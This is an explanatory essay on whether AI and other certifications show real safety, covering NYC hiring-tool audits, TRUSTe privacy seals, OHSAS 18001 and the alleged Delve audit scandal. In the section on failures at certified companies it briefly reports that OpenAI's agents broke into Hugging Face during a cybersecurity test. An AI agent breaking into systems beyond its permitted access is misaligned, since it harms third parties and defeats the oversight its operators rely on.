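*CORTEX* (2025), a paper on scoring AI risks, cites two studies, one in logistics and one in clinical settings, that report benefits after organisations adopted ISO/IEC 42001. These included resilience, reputation and customers' trust. Reputation is weak evidence of safety, because certification can improve it without any change to the product.

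ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act's conformity assessment and NIST's voluntary AI risk framework all lack a way to demonstrate good outcomes, according to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026). Certifiers therefore have little reason to collect the data researchers would want for judging whether certified companies and products do better.

Even if certified companies clearly had fewer failures, the cause could be that certification made them more careful or that careful companies were more likely to apply (selection). Suppose Lintwhistle's coding agent caused ten serious failures in the year before certification and eight in the year after, while the agent of an uncertified competitor of the same size caused five in each year. Certification may have cut Lintwhistle's failures by a fifth, but a buyer who chose the certified agent would still get the one with more failures.

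A buyer only needs to know which agent fails less, whatever the reason, but a government considering compulsory certification needs to know whether certification itself reduces failures, because the requirement would also cover companies that had chosen not to apply.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

The closest AI case involves a compulsory audit rather than a certificate. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023.

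The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare the rates at which a tool selects different groups. If Marrowby's tool shortlisted 20% of women and 30% of men, the ratio for women would be 0.67. In US practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish the 0.67 and keep using the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Only 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) a notice. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York, 14 (also 5%) had posted an audit.

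The researchers could count the employers that had complied, but they couldn't tell how many of the other 95% had broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, and each employer decides for itself whether it is covered. An employer with nothing on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law didn't apply, or might be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

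The published results are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with two low ratios before the students began their search.

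Employers had a financial reason to withhold poor results. The fine for a single continuing violation would be at most $547,500 a year, while a poor ratio on a public website could help someone bring a more expensive discrimination case. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 60 get poor results. If 36 of the 40 with good results publish them, but only four of the other 60 do, then 90% of the published audits will show good results, compared with 40% of all the audits.

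*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) identifies another problem, which would remain even if everyone published. The city's guidance appears to have auditors merge data from different jobs and even different employers. A tool might shortlist 40% of men and 20% of women for engineering jobs, and the reverse for nursing jobs. If 100 men and 100 women applied for each type of job, the merged rate would be 30% for both sexes, a perfect ratio of 1, even though the ratio within each type of job was 0.5.

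The audits therefore can't show whether the law has reduced discrimination. The law did change the behaviour of at least one employer, which told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. It is not known whether human recruiters treated its applicants there more fairly.

Better enforcement could have filled some of these gaps. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem in the posted audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

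Those 17 are not confirmed violations. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, explains that they concerned matters such as the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence and the data. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells these audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement. All 32 companies came from published lists of employers that had posted audits. The comparison therefore shows how carefully the department read what it was given, but does not cover employers that should have posted an audit and didn't.

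The department relied mostly on complaints to find those employers, but three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Its statement that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance is therefore not very reassuring. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

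That may change under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive department with a bigger budget and a new research division, and advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools now.

### Privacy seals and adverse selection

Websites have a longer history of certification than AI products. TRUSTe, a certification company, sold a privacy seal that sites could display to visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared about half a million popular sites with and without such seals, using ratings from the security company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software entered a fresh email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and looked for spyware.

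| Group | Sites | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Edelman found that sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when he accounted for popularity and type of site, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests.

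Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, which occurs in markets where the worst risks are the most eager to take part, as when bad drivers buy more insurance. A site that sends junk mail has a lot to gain from looking respectable, and if the certifier barely checks, the site can get a seal for little more than the fee. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments. A seal is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal was on about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones.

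BBBOnLine, a rival scheme, examined applicants more closely, and its members look better in the table. But three bad sites are too few to prove much, and the difference was not statistically significant. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the estimated difference was reversed, though it was not significant either. The closer checks were also slow, and the scheme had issued only 631 certificates when it closed to new applicants. The comparison shows that TRUSTe's approach worked badly, but it is only weak evidence that a stricter one works well.

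TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of Edelman's study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something first. Both statements could be true without contradicting Edelman, because a seal program can improve every site it certifies and still attract sites that were worse to begin with. Edelman compared sites at one point in time, so he could not measure improvement.

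TRUSTe could have made a better objection, that SiteAdvisor marked sites down for sending too much email and for offering downloads with adware, neither of which TRUSTe's rules restricted. Many of the 50 sites may therefore have kept every promise the seal covered. But visitors were unlikely to know what the seal left out, and Edelman argues that they took it as a general sign of good conduct. He discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

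TRUSTe's seal seems to have become less informative as more sites obtained it. In January 1998 it had 28 certified sites, none of which was later rated untrustworthy. By January 2006 it had 1,554, of which 3.4% were rated untrustworthy. For these figures, Edelman had to judge past members by their current behaviour. The same could happen to ISO/IEC 42001. Companies such as Google and AWS helped to make the certificate respectable, and a careless supplier can now benefit from holding it too, unless its certifier turns it down.

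### A process standard with better results

OHSAS 18001, a workplace health and safety standard, is more similar to ISO/IEC 42001 because it requires procedures and doesn't set a maximum number of injuries. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined records from some of the world's largest certification bodies for 1995 to 2016 with government data on injuries at individual American workplaces.

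Certified workplaces were safer, partly because safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification. This is the opposite of what happened with TRUSTe. To isolate the effect of certification, the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group changed, crediting certification only with the additional improvement in the certified group. They estimated that certified workplaces had 20% fewer injuries and illnesses than they would have had without certification, and 24% fewer cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work.

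This finding is serious evidence against the claim that a process standard can't improve results. But matching can only account for differences recorded in the data. A factory might hire a stricter safety manager and apply for a certificate in the same year, and the manager might have caused the improvement. Research on the same standard in other countries has also found weaker effects or none, so 20% is a favourable estimate.

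It is harder to say how much of this would carry over to AI. An unguarded saw is a familiar danger that stays in the same place for years, and the injuries it causes are usually obvious. An AI company's procedures have to deal with failures that may go unnoticed, in a model that the company may replace within months.

### What a study of AI certificates would need

Edelman and Viswanathan's team both used failure counts that were compiled by someone other than the certifier and covered certified and uncertified organisations in the same way. AI researchers mostly lack such counts. A similar study of AI would also need the date and scope of each certificate, how heavily customers used each product, and failure counts from before certification.

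Public databases of AI incidents are a poor way to judge whether certified companies do better. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared the two main ones, which held 657 and 905 reports in May 2024. Both depend on voluntary reports, and they record different details. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) sorted 133 incidents reported between 30 May and 17 November 2025 and classed 61% as misuse and 27% as unreliable outputs. Bias and drift (a gradual loss of accuracy), which a good management system ought to catch, were rare in the data, and the paper suggests this is because companies often keep such failures to themselves.

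Raw incident counts would make popular products look dangerous. A platform with ten million users and 40 reported incidents has four incidents per million users, while one with 100,000 users and two incidents has 20 per million. Most of the best-known suppliers hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so raw counts could make certification look harmful.

Serious failures are rare enough that a study of whether certification reduces them would have to be large. Suppose 3% of uncertified suppliers have a serious breach each year and certification halves the rate. Researchers would have to follow about 1,500 certified and 1,500 uncertified suppliers for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

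Testing products directly would show sooner whether certified ones do better. If a university ran the same 500 attacks on 30 certified coding agents and 30 uncertified ones, buyers would learn whether the certified agents resist attacks better. To find out whether certification causes the improvement, a government could offer to pay for audits and choose among the applicants by lottery, much as the Gujarat researchers assigned factories at random. Testers would attack every applicant's product before the lottery and again a year later. Because the lottery is random, any difference between winners and losers beyond what chance would explain could be attributed to the audit.

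### Failures at certified companies

A failure at one certified company can show whether the certificate covered that kind of failure, but not whether certified companies do better, because some will have failures even if certification works.

OpenAI, which holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, had one of the most serious AI failures of 2026 when its agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Its SOC 2 coverage is for named products, so it probably did not include the test, which mainly involved an internal model. It is less clear whether the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covered the test, because its published scope mentions "models" without specifying which. Even if it did, the break-in alone would not prove the certificate wrong, because the certificate attests only to a process, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. The certificate would be in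 doubt if OpenAI had skipped a risk assessment that its own procedures required. METR's investigation does not settle whether that happened, because it did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

In March 2026, an anonymous writer alleged that Delve, a start-up that sells software for preparing audits, made up evidence for its clients and wrote auditors' conclusions, which audit firms then approved without real checks (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). The allegations cover SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. *The Delve Scandal*, by the compliance vendor Captain Compliance, traces them to a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports that allegedly contained conclusions written in advance.

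Delve denies the allegations. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called them "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to Infinity Compliance. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that the company attributed the similarities between reports to standard templates. The allegations are not findings by a court or regulator.

Templates could reasonably explain some of the similarities. Two start-ups that use the same cloud service may well describe their controls in the same words, and a draft can contain text that the auditor intends to replace. But templates would not explain finished test results that an auditor wrote before seeing any evidence. Comparing the final reports with the auditors' working papers, which record what they examined and when, would settle the matter.

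If the allegations against Delve are true, its clients' SOC 2 reports lacked the independent testing that makes such reports worth reading. That would not mean the clients had poor security, since some may have had excellent controls that nobody checked. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be the ones facing liability.

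Reports disagree about who Delve's clients were. Inc. names Lovable among the clients moving to a rival, while Infinity Compliance reports Lovable's statement that it is not a Delve customer. Both could be right if Lovable had already left. Lovable's AIUC-1 certificate came from a different scheme.

A customer who doubts a supplier's SOC 2 report can ask the accounting firm that signed it whether it is genuine. The customer can also ask the supplier for the evidence behind two or three tests, such as the list of former employees whose accounts the auditor checked. A supplier that went through a real audit should be able to find that list.
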